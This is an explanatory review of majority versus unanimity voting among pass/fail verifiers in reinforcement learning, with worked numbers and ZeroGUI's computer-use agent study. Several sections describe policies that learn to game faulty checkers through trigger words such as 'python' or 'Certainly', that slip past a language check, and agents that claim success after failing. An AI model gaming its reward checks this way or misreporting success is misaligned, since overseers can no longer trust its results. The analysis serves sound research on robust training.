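# Majority voting versus unanimous agreement among pass/fail verifiers in reinforcement learning

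## Pass/fail rewards, verifier errors and voting rules

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward is often just 1 or 0. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its models on such problems with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained is the policy. A verifier is any program or model that returns pass or fail on an output, such as a script that compares an answer with a key, a suite of unit tests, a proof checker, or a second language model, called a judge.

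Verifiers make mistakes, and one remedy is to run several on every output and combine their verdicts into one reward. A majority rule rewards an output if more than half of the verifiers pass it, while a unanimity rule rewards it only if all of them do. The choice of rule matters because the policy learns only from the combined verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs.

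### How verdicts become an update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used training methods for pass/fail rewards, compares each output's reward with those of other outputs to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one iteration into four steps. The policy samples a group of outputs to one prompt. The verifier scores each of them. The training program then computes an advantage for each output:

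advantage = (reward of the output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Last, it adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If one output in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing output has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures about −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. A lone success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one of several, which helps if the output is correct but does harm if the verifier passed it by mistake.

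If all eight outputs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G outputs will all pass or all fail as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where each output passes independently with probability p. For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when p is 50%, 66% when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%.

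Uniform groups are common in practice. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that more than 35% of prompts produced no learning signal in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no signal at the lowest point of training. A strict voting rule lowers p, which makes uniform groups more common.

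### Two kinds of error and the factor J

A verifier can err by passing a wrong output (a false positive) or failing a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that fail. The true-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that pass, is one minus the false-negative rate.

Different verifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. A script that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key reads "1/2", while unit tests accept faulty programs if no test triggers the fault. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language-model verifier.

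How much do such errors weaken training? The answer is simple if they are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct and on nothing else about it. Write t for the true-positive rate, f for the false-positive rate, and p for the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. A correct output then earns an average reward of t and a wrong one an average of f. The mean reward over all outputs is

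p·t + (1 − p)·f = f + p·(t − f)

Now subtract that mean, as GRPO does. A correct output is left with an average of (1 − p)·(t − f), and a wrong output with −p·(t − f). A perfect verifier, with t = 1 and f = 0, would have left them with 1 − p and −p. Random errors thus multiply both numbers by the same factor,

J = t − f

that is, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians know as Youden's index. The language-model verifier on MATH-500 has a J of about 0.50 and the rule-based checker about 0.90.

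Rad and colleagues show that if J is positive, training shifts probability from wrong outputs to correct ones. If J is negative, the shift reverses, and if J is zero, the policy drifts. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python programming tasks with rewards corrupted by controlled amounts. Accuracy on held-out prompts rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In their idealized model, the size of a positive J affects only the speed of training, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point.

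That last result depends on the set-up. Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor J, written as one minus the sum of the two error rates, and proves that with such a penalty random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. This happens because J weakens the effect of the reward while the penalty keeps its full strength. The policy still ends up better than it began, but more training steps will not recover the lost accuracy.

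J is also incomplete for random errors, because it weights false positive and false negative rates equally. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, as tabulated by Gupta and Joshi, a policy that scored 20.8 with clean rewards scored 16.0 at a J of 0.3 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 at the same J when most were false positives. This modest difference favors the stricter verifier. A larger gap in the theory concerns exploitable false positives. These are wrong outputs that pass because of some trigger the policy can learn to produce. Such errors are not random, and their rate rises as the policy learns the trigger, so a J measured before training is a poor guide to them.

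### Voting rules and Condorcet's theorem

Majority and unanimity belong to one family. A k-of-n rule rewards an output if at least k of n verifiers pass it. With five verifiers, majority is the 3-of-5 rule and unanimity the 5-of-5 rule. Suppose that every verifier has the same rates t and f, and that the verifiers err independently: once it is settled whether an output is correct, one verifier's verdict carries no information about another's. The number of passes then follows the binomial distribution, and the panel as a whole has these rates:

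panel true-positive rate = Σ C(n, j) · tʲ · (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ

panel false-positive rate = Σ C(n, j) · fʲ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Both sums run over j from k to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n verifiers pass the output. Unanimity requires k = n, so each sum has only one term and the rates are tⁿ and fⁿ.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to a verifier that passes a certain wrong output one time in four. In three independent calls, the verifier passes the output exactly twice with probability 3 · (1/4)² · (3/4) = 9/64 and all three times with probability 1/64. The output is therefore accepted with probability 10/64, or 5/32, under majority voting, 1/64 under unanimity, and 37/64 under a rule that requires only one pass.

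The classical argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version of the first condition that requires voters to be competent in every state of the world. For example, a judge must be right more often than wrong about guilty defendants, and also about innocent ones. For verifiers, the two states are "this output is correct" and "this output is wrong", so each verifier must pass more than half of correct outputs and fail more than half of wrong ones. A verifier can have high overall accuracy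 without doing both. If 10% of outputs are correct, a verifier that passes 40% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones gives the right verdict almost 90% of the time. Yet a majority vote of five such verifiers is stricter than any one of them, and passes only 32% of correct outputs.

When independent voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them pushes the probability of a correct majority toward zero (Aksu, 2026, *Odds Law*). Suppose independent verifiers each pass 80% of correct outputs but also 60% of wrong ones. A majority of five passes 68% of wrong outputs, a majority of eleven passes 75%, and a very large panel would pass nearly all of them. Under a unanimity rule, adding verifiers makes a wrong output less likely to pass, even when each verifier passes more than half of wrong outputs. Five of these verifiers unanimously pass only 8% of wrong outputs, though they also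 unanimously pass only 33% of correct ones.

A higher false-positive rate need not make the rewarded outputs worse, because voting also raises the true-positive rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, states that majority voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct if and only if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. With verifiers that accept 80% of correct outputs and 60% of incorrect ones, five votes multiply true acceptances by 1.18 and false ones by 1.14, so voting helps slightly. With eleven votes the factors are 1.24 and 1.26, so the panel is slightly worse than a single verifier. Iyengar found that real language-model judges met the condition for harm on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

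Condorcet's second condition, independence, is harder to satisfy. Verifiers that never communicate may still share training data or instructions, or be fooled by the same kind of plausible argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. They produce correlated errors, meaning that verifiers err on the same outputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight judges. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 14% would have done so, even if each judge had accepted half of all wrong answers. Correlation can reduce a panel's number of effective votes, the number of independent verifiers that would provide as much information, far below its number of members.

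### Five verifiers under each rule

Suppose that five independent verifiers each pass 80% of correct outputs and 25% of wrong ones. Each has a J of 0.55, close to that of the language-model verifier on MATH-500. Both of Condorcet's conditions hold, because the verifiers are right 80% of the time on correct outputs and 75% of the time on wrong ones. Suppose also that the prompts are hard and only 10% of the policy's outputs are correct. The binomial formulas give these rates.

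| Rule | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | J | Rewarded outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 80% | 25% | 0.55 | 26% |
| At least 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 0.24 | 13% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.63 | 23% |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority) | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.84 | 50% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.72 | 84% |
| All 5 (unanimity) | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.33 | 97% |

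Majority voting passes more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones than a single verifier, and it has the highest J of any rule in the table. But only about half of the outputs it rewards are correct. Wrong outputs outnumber correct ones nine to one, so the 10.4% of wrong outputs that pass are about as numerous as the 94.2% of correct outputs that pass. Nearly everything unanimity rewards is correct, but it rejects two thirds of the correct outputs, and its J is lower than a single verifier's. The 4-of-5 rule is an attractive compromise here because it passes more than twice as many correct outputs as unanimity, and 84% of the outputs it rewards are correct.

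The 97% follows more quickly from Aksu's odds law, a form of Bayes' rule. Each passed check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, the rate at which a verifier passes correct outputs divided by the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. When several independent checks all pass, their ratios multiply. The odds of correctness start at 1 to 9, and each pass multiplies them by 0.80/0.25 = 3.2. Five passes multiply them by 3.2⁵, or about 336, which gives odds of about 37 to 1, a probability of 97%. But requiring all five passes rejects about two-thirds of correct outputs, since each survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The policy therefore has to produce about 31 outputs for every correct one that earns a reward, against about 11 under majority voting.

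Based on J alone, the policy would learn about two and a half times as fast under majority voting as under unanimity, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows that difference. Gupta and Joshi note that J is the exact scaling factor after the group mean is subtracted. With the division included, Rad and colleagues give the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs as J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Unanimity makes rewards rare, which makes σ small, so dividing by it enlarges the signal. When 10% of outputs are correct, the gap is 2.15 for majority and 1.81 for unanimity, much closer than the J values of 0.84 and 0.33. These figures apply to very large groups. Many small groups contain no rewards at all, so they have no signal to enlarge.

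These figures all assume that the verifiers make errors independently. If all five made the same mistakes, every rule would give the results in the table's first row, where 80% of correct outputs and 25% of wrong ones pass, and 26% of rewarded outputs are correct. Real panels fall somewhere between independent and identical errors.

### When rewards become rare

Reward sparsity means that too few outputs are rewarded, so many groups provide no learning signal. The following example shows how the voting rule affects sparsity. It uses the same five verifiers, groups of eight outputs, and harder prompts on which only 5% of outputs are correct. Even a perfect verifier would find a correct output in only 34% of these groups.

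Under majority voting, an output is correct and rewarded with probability 0.05 × 0.942 = 0.047, so a group of eight contains at least one rewarded correct output with probability 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁸, or about 32%. With a perfect verifier it would be about 34%. Under unanimity, the probability is 0.05 × 0.328 = 0.016 for one output and about 12% for a group. This means that in roughly two thirds of the groups containing a correct output, no correct output is rewarded and the policy can't learn from one.

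False positives also create groups with a signal, which complicates the comparison. Under majority voting, about 72% of groups contain at least one reward, but 40% of all groups have rewards only for wrong outputs. Under unanimity, only 13% of groups contain a reward, and less than 1% of all groups have rewards only for wrong outputs. So among the groups that move the policy, more than half under majority voting have no correct output rewarded, compared with about one in twenty under unanimity.

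Most of those misleading groups contain no correct output, so the update favors some wrong outputs over others. If the errors are random, different wrong outputs pass each time, and their effects largely cancel over many groups. The smaller but consistent push toward correct outputs then prevails, as a positive J requires. If the errors share a cause, the same kind of wrong output keeps passing and the effects don't cancel. Majority voting's extra signal is therefore useful only to the extent that its false positives are spread across different kinds of wrong output.

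Extra sampling can recover some of what unanimity loses. Zhang and colleagues note that when a fraction f of prompts yields no signal, keeping the same number of useful prompts in a batch means sampling 1/(1 − f) times as many. In this example, the multiplier is about 1.4 for majority voting and 7.7 for unanimity. The extra computation is substantial, since every additional output also needs five verdicts.

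The difference between the rules shrinks as the policy improves. Once half of the policy's outputs are correct, 90% of the outputs that majority voting rewards are correct, compared with 99.7% for unanimity, and 76% of groups contain at least one rewarded output even under unanimity. The choice therefore matters most on hard prompts, where majority voting can reward more wrong outputs than correct ones and unanimity can reject the few correct outputs there are.

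## Training on planted verifier errors

The calculations so far treat verifier errors as random, but a policy can also learn which wrong outputs a verifier accepts. Measuring that effect requires a task with known answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one kind of error at a time in this checker, trained a policy on the faulty verdicts, and tracked the policy's true accuracy with the original checker.

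The policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two small open models. Each training step used 64 problems with four outputs per problem, and the main runs lasted 500 steps. The researchers chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the checker made no errors.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Some of the planted errors were random. The checker reversed its verdict on a fixed share of wrong outputs, or of correct ones, and the policy could not change that share. Other errors were systematic, meaning they depended on a property of the output. One faulty checker passed every output containing the word "python", another passed every output containing "Certainly", and a third passed wrong answers that were close to the true value. Other checkers failed correct answers written in a certain format.

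After training, the researchers tested each policy on 500 new problems:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong outputs pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Half of correct outputs fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct outputs with a common formula marker fail | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the true value pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
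| Every output with "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Every output with "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. One is a delay, in which true accuracy lags behind the error-free run but ends up close to it. Random errors and format-based false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct outputs.

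In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls well below the error-free level. This happened with the checker that accepted near misses because its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every output in every group passed, so the advantages were zero and the policy had nothing more to learn from.

Collapse means that true accuracy falls during training, in the worst case to almost zero. The two trigger words led to such different results because the models answered differently with each. With "Certainly", the policy started with the word, then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that gets the sum wrong.

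The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Which triggers do harm

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain the trigger, compute each one's advantage using the correct checker, and average:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain trigger t

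A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than others in their groups. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them show the range of results:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
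|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread together with correct answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage did great harm if they were common but very little if they were rare. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt's instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it died out.

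Gupta and Joshi summarize this predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency, but a single product doesn't fit the four phrases. "To the result" has the product furthest from zero, yet it lowered accuracy far less than "reason step by" did. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat the two quantities as separate factors. In their account, the sign of the conditional advantage largely determines the kind of damage, and the frequency matters most when that sign is negative.

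Whether a trigger is exploitable also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it. Triggers based on output length were hard to exploit for all but a few lengths, and mostly just delayed training.

In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that the only wrong answers it passed were on one side of the true value. Although this checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than before, the policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Unanimity likewise accepts only a subset of the wrong outputs that majority voting accepts, but that subset can still do more damage if its errors are consistent.

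### Triggers that work only some of the time

A panel of verifiers often makes a trigger less reliable without disabling it. Egashira and colleagues tested unreliable triggers by varying how often "python" triggered a false pass. At 100%, training collapsed. At 80%, it was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run started to fail before recovering after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the trigger, and training was close to normal.

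Gupta and Joshi attribute the last result to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage is calculated with the correct checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A more likely explanation is that using the trigger competes with solving the problem. A wrong output with a trigger that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, while an ordinary attempt earns an average reward equal to the policy's current accuracy. Solving the problem therefore earns more on average once accuracy passes 50%. If the trigger works 80% of the time, accuracy has to pass 80%, and if the trigger always works, solving the problem never earns more.

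If a trigger fools each of three independent verifiers 70% of the time, majority voting rewards a wrong output containing the trigger with probability 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784, since at least two verifiers must be fooled. Unanimity rewards it with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Majority voting therefore makes the trigger more reliable than it was against one verifier, with a success rate close to the 80% that badly delayed training. Unanimity lowers the success rate below the 50% that the policies ignored.

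This comparison is too generous to unanimity, because the planted-trigger runs rewarded every correct answer and a real panel would not. If each verifier passes 80% of correct outputs, the competition looks like this (leaving out wrong outputs that pass without the trigger):

| Rule | Wrong output with trigger passes | Correct output passes | Accuracy above which solving pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
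| One verifier | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| All three | 34.3% | 51.2% | 67% |

Majority voting increases both pass rates by the same factor here, so it protects no better than a single verifier. Unanimity lowers the accuracy threshold to 67%, which a policy is much more likely to reach.

Unanimity helps only if the trigger passes less often than a correct answer does. Against a trigger that fools each verifier 90% of the time, unanimity would reward 73% of wrong outputs with the trigger and 51% of correct outputs without it. Using the trigger would then bring a higher average reward however accurate the model is, and the advantage would be larger than under majority voting. Such triggers exist; Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases produced average false-positive rates of 67% and 81% in two large open judges, and individual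 rates of up to 95%.

Independence matters just as much. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford course project, give a formula for two verifiers that must both pass an output. If their false-positive rates are p and q and their errors have correlation ρ, the combined rate is

ρ·p + (1 − ρ)·p·q

With ρ = 0 the rates multiply, and with ρ = 1 the second verifier adds nothing. In a replay of recorded outputs, using a real language-model judge as the second verifier cut the share of the learning signal that went to false positives by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 7 for an idealized judge. No policy was trained with this arrangement. For the three verifiers above, setting ρ = 0.5 raises unanimity's 34% to 52%, while majority voting stays at about 74%. Some triggers fool every judge on a panel at once, and no voting rule helps against them.

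### When correct answers fail

The drawback of requiring unanimity is that it rejects some correct outputs, so it matters how policies respond to systematic false negatives. In the most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues marked every correct answer as wrong if a language-detection program classified it as English. At first almost no correct output earned a reward. The false-negative rate then dropped quickly, and accuracy rose after a longer delay than with the formatting rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detection program misclassify its answers.

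So a policy can recover from a very high false-negative rate if it can find some form of correct answer that passes. This is encouraging for unanimity, though the policy may pick up strange habits in the process. If a verifier rejects every correct answer to a certain kind of problem, however, Egashira and colleagues note that training on that kind of problem can at best plateau. One such verifier is enough to cause this under unanimity, but under majority voting the others can outvote it.

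Another of their experiments amounts to a two-member unanimity rule. They combined the "Certainly" fault with the rejection of English, so an output passed only if it was judged non-English and was either correct or contained "Certainly". The combination delayed Qwen's learning instead of making it plateau, because a model answering in Chinese rarely writes "Certainly". OLMo, which had kept writing in English, collapsed completely and did worse than with the "Certainly" fault alone. Adding a strict verifier to a lenient one can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the policy gets around the strict one.

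### Random errors at equal J

The best direct evidence on random errors comes from Rad and colleagues, who found that a higher J led to more learning within a fixed number of steps. In their Python experiments, they trained on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Accuracy rose from about 12.8% to 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, it fell to 0.16%.

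The two settings at J = 0.3 mentioned earlier each had only one kind of error. The verifier behind the 16.0% result failed 70% of correct outputs and passed no wrong ones, while the one behind the 14.6% result passed 70% of wrong outputs and failed no correct ones. The 1.4-point difference is only about eight of the 594 problems, but it is a sizable part of either policy's gain.

Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the theory predicts that errors die out faster late in training when there are no false negatives. Their J/σ formula for the gap in advantage between correct and wrong outputs explains the result better. When few outputs are correct, false negatives make rewards rare and σ small, which strengthens the signal, as it did for unanimity. If the policy solves each problem 12.8% of the time, the gap in groups of eight is about 0.75 with only false negatives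 and 0.60 with only false positives. The two gaps are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that the gap is larger with only false positives.

False positives should therefore hurt more on hard problems and false negatives more on easy ones. Other results loosely fit this. In the OLMo runs of Egashira and colleagues, where accuracy climbed much higher, random false negatives hurt more than random false positives at the same J of 0.5 (accuracy was 80.0% with false negatives and 87.4% with false positives). Qwen showed a small difference in the other direction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also found that false negatives hurt more, in two small Qwen models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Sampling more outputs per prompt did not close the gap to clean training.

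### Maximize J or put precision first?

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved disagreement over whether to choose a verifier by maximizing J or by prioritizing precision, the share of passed outputs that are correct. For a panel, the two criteria often favor different voting rules. In the earlier example with five verifiers, majority voting had the higher J (0.84 against 0.33), while unanimity had the higher precision (97% against 50%).

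When verifiers are lenient, maximizing J (the pass rate on correct outputs minus the pass rate on wrong ones) can favor unanimity. For example, if three independent verifiers each pass 95% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, J is 0.64 under unanimity and 0.34 under majority voting.

The sources behind the two positions are also less opposed than the survey suggests. It cites Rad and colleagues for maximizing J, but they warn in the same list of recommendations that false positives are "especially dangerous". It cites *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) for favoring precision, but the current version of that paper says its experiments cannot establish a general preference. When Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, they applied each error to a whole group at once, so that either all the correct outputs failed or all the wrong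 ones passed. In both cases every output in the group gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal, so swapping the two rates has no effect.

Plesner and colleagues also trained a policy with each of two language-model judges. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real unit tests. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision. This is weak evidence that precision matters, because there was only one run per judge and each judge's precision depends partly on the policy it trained. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses a formal proof checker, makes the stronger claim that high precision is the dominant factor in stable training.

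The two sides disagree mostly because they assume different kinds of verifier error. Maximizing J makes sense if errors are random, because the error rates stay the same throughout training. It can also work for real faults that the policy doesn't learn to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that weak test suites had a positive J and that their false positives did not multiply. Prioritizing precision makes sense if the policy can exploit some false positives, because a few early in training can grow to nearly all of its outputs.

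The planted errors show how misleading J can be in that case. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial outputs, and about four in five outputs were wrong, so the checker's false-positive rate was at most about 16% and its J at least 0.84. OLMo ended at 2% accuracy when trained with this checker, but reached 87.4% with one that had random false positives and a J of only 0.5.

High precision at the start is no guarantee either, as the one-sided range of near misses showed. The two cases differ in whether the false-positive rate rises during training. A developer can detect a rise by regularly scoring a sample of the policy's outputs with a slower, more reliable checker. Using that checker for the reward in some training steps can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker for one step in ten, plateaus mostly turned into delays, but they had to use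 it for one step in two to prevent collapse. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger while also learning to solve the problem.

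## A computer-use agent rewarded only when four checks agree

Most tasks on a computer screen lack the kind of exact checker available for the decimal sums in the planted-error experiments. A computer-use agent is a model that looks at screenshots and operates ordinary software by clicking, scrolling and typing. If a user asks it to change the folder where the VLC media player saves recordings, someone has to write a script specifically for that task to check the setting automatically. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) replaced such scripts with a judge that assessed each run four times, and they rewarded the agent only if all four verdicts were "success".

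### The tasks, the judge and the training

The policies were two open agents, UI-TARS-7B-DPO and Aguvis-7B, each with seven billion parameters. The main test was OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop that involve web browsing, office programs and system settings. Thirty are impossible by design, and the agent should report that they can't be done. A second test, AndroidLab, has 138 tasks on a phone.

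GPT-4o received a screenshot and some example tasks and proposed new ones, some of them impossible. It wrote more than 4,000 desktop tasks, and the researchers trained the agent on 725 of them.

The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open language model that also reads images. It received the instruction and every screenshot from the run, described what success should look like, went through the screenshots one by one, and scored the final state 1 or 0. It did not see the text the agent wrote during the run, because agents sometimes claim success after failing. Each of the four calls used a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model choose its words partly at random, so the same screenshots can get different verdicts.

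Yang and colleagues designed the judge mainly to avoid false positives. They argue that a positive reward shows the policy what to do, while a negative one gives less specific guidance. GRPO supports this argument when successes are rare, because it strongly reinforces a lone success. In their groups of 64 runs, a lone pass gets an advantage of about +7.9. Every action in a run receives the run's advantage, so one false positive reinforces a whole sequence of mistaken clicks. The argument reverses on tasks that the agent nearly always completes, where a lone false negative gets about −7.9.

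Such large groups also make the sparse rewards from requiring unanimity less of a problem. When a group gave no learning signal, the training program sampled more to replace it, so rare rewards mainly increased the computation needed.

After training on the generated tasks, the agents trained on the benchmark's own test tasks, with the judge's verdicts in place of the official scripts.

### What the four votes changed

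The researchers labeled a random set of UI-TARS runs by hand and used them to compare the errors of several versions of the judge. They also trained a separate agent with each version. Recall in this table is the true-positive rate, and the last column gives the trained agent's success on test tasks.

| What the judge saw | Calls | Precision | Recall | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | One | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
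| All screenshots | Four, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |
| All screenshots and the agent's statements | One | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |

Precision and recall together show how many failed runs the judge accepted for every run that really succeeded:

accepted failures per actual success = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The number of accepted failures per successful run was 0.53 without voting and 0.32 with it, so voting cut accepted failures by about 40%. It also cut accepted successes by about 17%, from 61.7% to 51.1% of successful runs. All the percentages fit a sample with 47 successful runs, in which the single call would have accepted 29 successes and 25 failures, and the four calls 24 successes and 15 failures.

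Showing the judge the agent's own statements had the opposite effect. On the same count, the judge accepted six more successes but 19 more failures. Showing it these statements would be especially risky in a long training run, since a policy could learn to get failures accepted by claiming success convincingly.

If the four verdicts had been independent, requiring all four to pass would have reduced recall to 0.617⁴, or about 14%. The measured recall was 51%, equivalent to about 1.4 independent calls. The verdicts were therefore strongly correlated, and a successful run that passed once usually passed all four times.

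This inference depends on the voting rule, which the paper describes inconsistently. Its implementation section and appendix specify unanimity, but the overview figure's caption mentions majority voting. If three passes out of four had been enough, independent calls would have given a recall of 50%, very close to the measured value. Unanimity with correlated verdicts is still the more likely explanation, because repeated calls to one model on the same input tend to return nearly identical verdicts.

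Correlation between the calls weakens unanimity's protection against rewarding failed runs, but it also means that fewer successful runs go unrewarded. If a single call passes 25% of failed runs, for example, four independent calls would all pass only 0.4% of them, whereas correlated calls that reduce the rate by 40% would all pass 15%. If the agent completes a task 5% of the time and recall is 51%, a group of 64 runs contains at least one rewarded success 81% of the time. With the 14% recall of independent calls, it would do so only 37% of the time.

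Across the three trained agents, task success rises with precision and falls with recall, which fits the view that precision matters more. It is less clear whether voting raised or lowered J. Voting raised J if more than a third of the labeled runs succeeded, and lowered it if fewer did. UI-TARS completed about 18% of OSWorld tasks before training, which is below a third, but the generated tasks may have been easier.

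The ablation is also weak evidence for unanimity specifically, because it compares voting with no voting and includes no agent trained under a majority rule. Training and testing covered only one part of OSWorld, with tasks in Chrome, the Thunderbird email program and VLC. Voting improved the score by 1.6 points, but the table gives no measure of variation. On the full benchmark, scores from repeated tests of the same UI-TARS agent had a standard deviation of about one point.

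### The agents' scores in 2025

With the full method, UI-TARS rose from 17.7% to 20.2% on OSWorld and from 45.7% to 47.5% on AndroidLab. Aguvis rose from 3.0% to 4.9% on OSWorld. These results are from May 2025, when the best score Yang and colleagues listed for comparison was 22.7%. Agents have improved greatly since. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version of OSWorld, though they allowed 50 steps per task instead of 15.

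UI-TARS improved more on the feasible tasks, from 11.3% to 15.8%. The two sets of scores imply that it recognized fewer of the 30 impossible tasks, down from about 27 to about 21. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge lacked enough knowledge of particular programs to identify impossible tasks, and that false positives made the agent overconfident. Voting does little to fix the first problem because all four calls rely on the same model's knowledge.

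### Majority and unanimity on the same runs

*CUARewardBench*, by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team (2025), directly compares the two rules for judges of computer-use agents, though without any training. The team had people label 272 runs by seven agents, with 139 successes and 133 failures, and tested judges built from two open models, GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Some judges used a strict prompt with added questions about redundant steps and the first error, and others used the more lenient prompt from ZeroGUI. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

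| Judges and rule | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, strict prompt, one call | 107 of 139 | 22 of 133 | 83% |
| The same judge twice, both must pass | 91 | 17 | 84% |
| GLM and Qwen, strict prompt, both must pass | 82 | 9 | 90% |
| Those two plus GLM with the lenient prompt, majority | 120 | 27 | 82% |
| The same three, all must pass | 79 | 9 | 90% |

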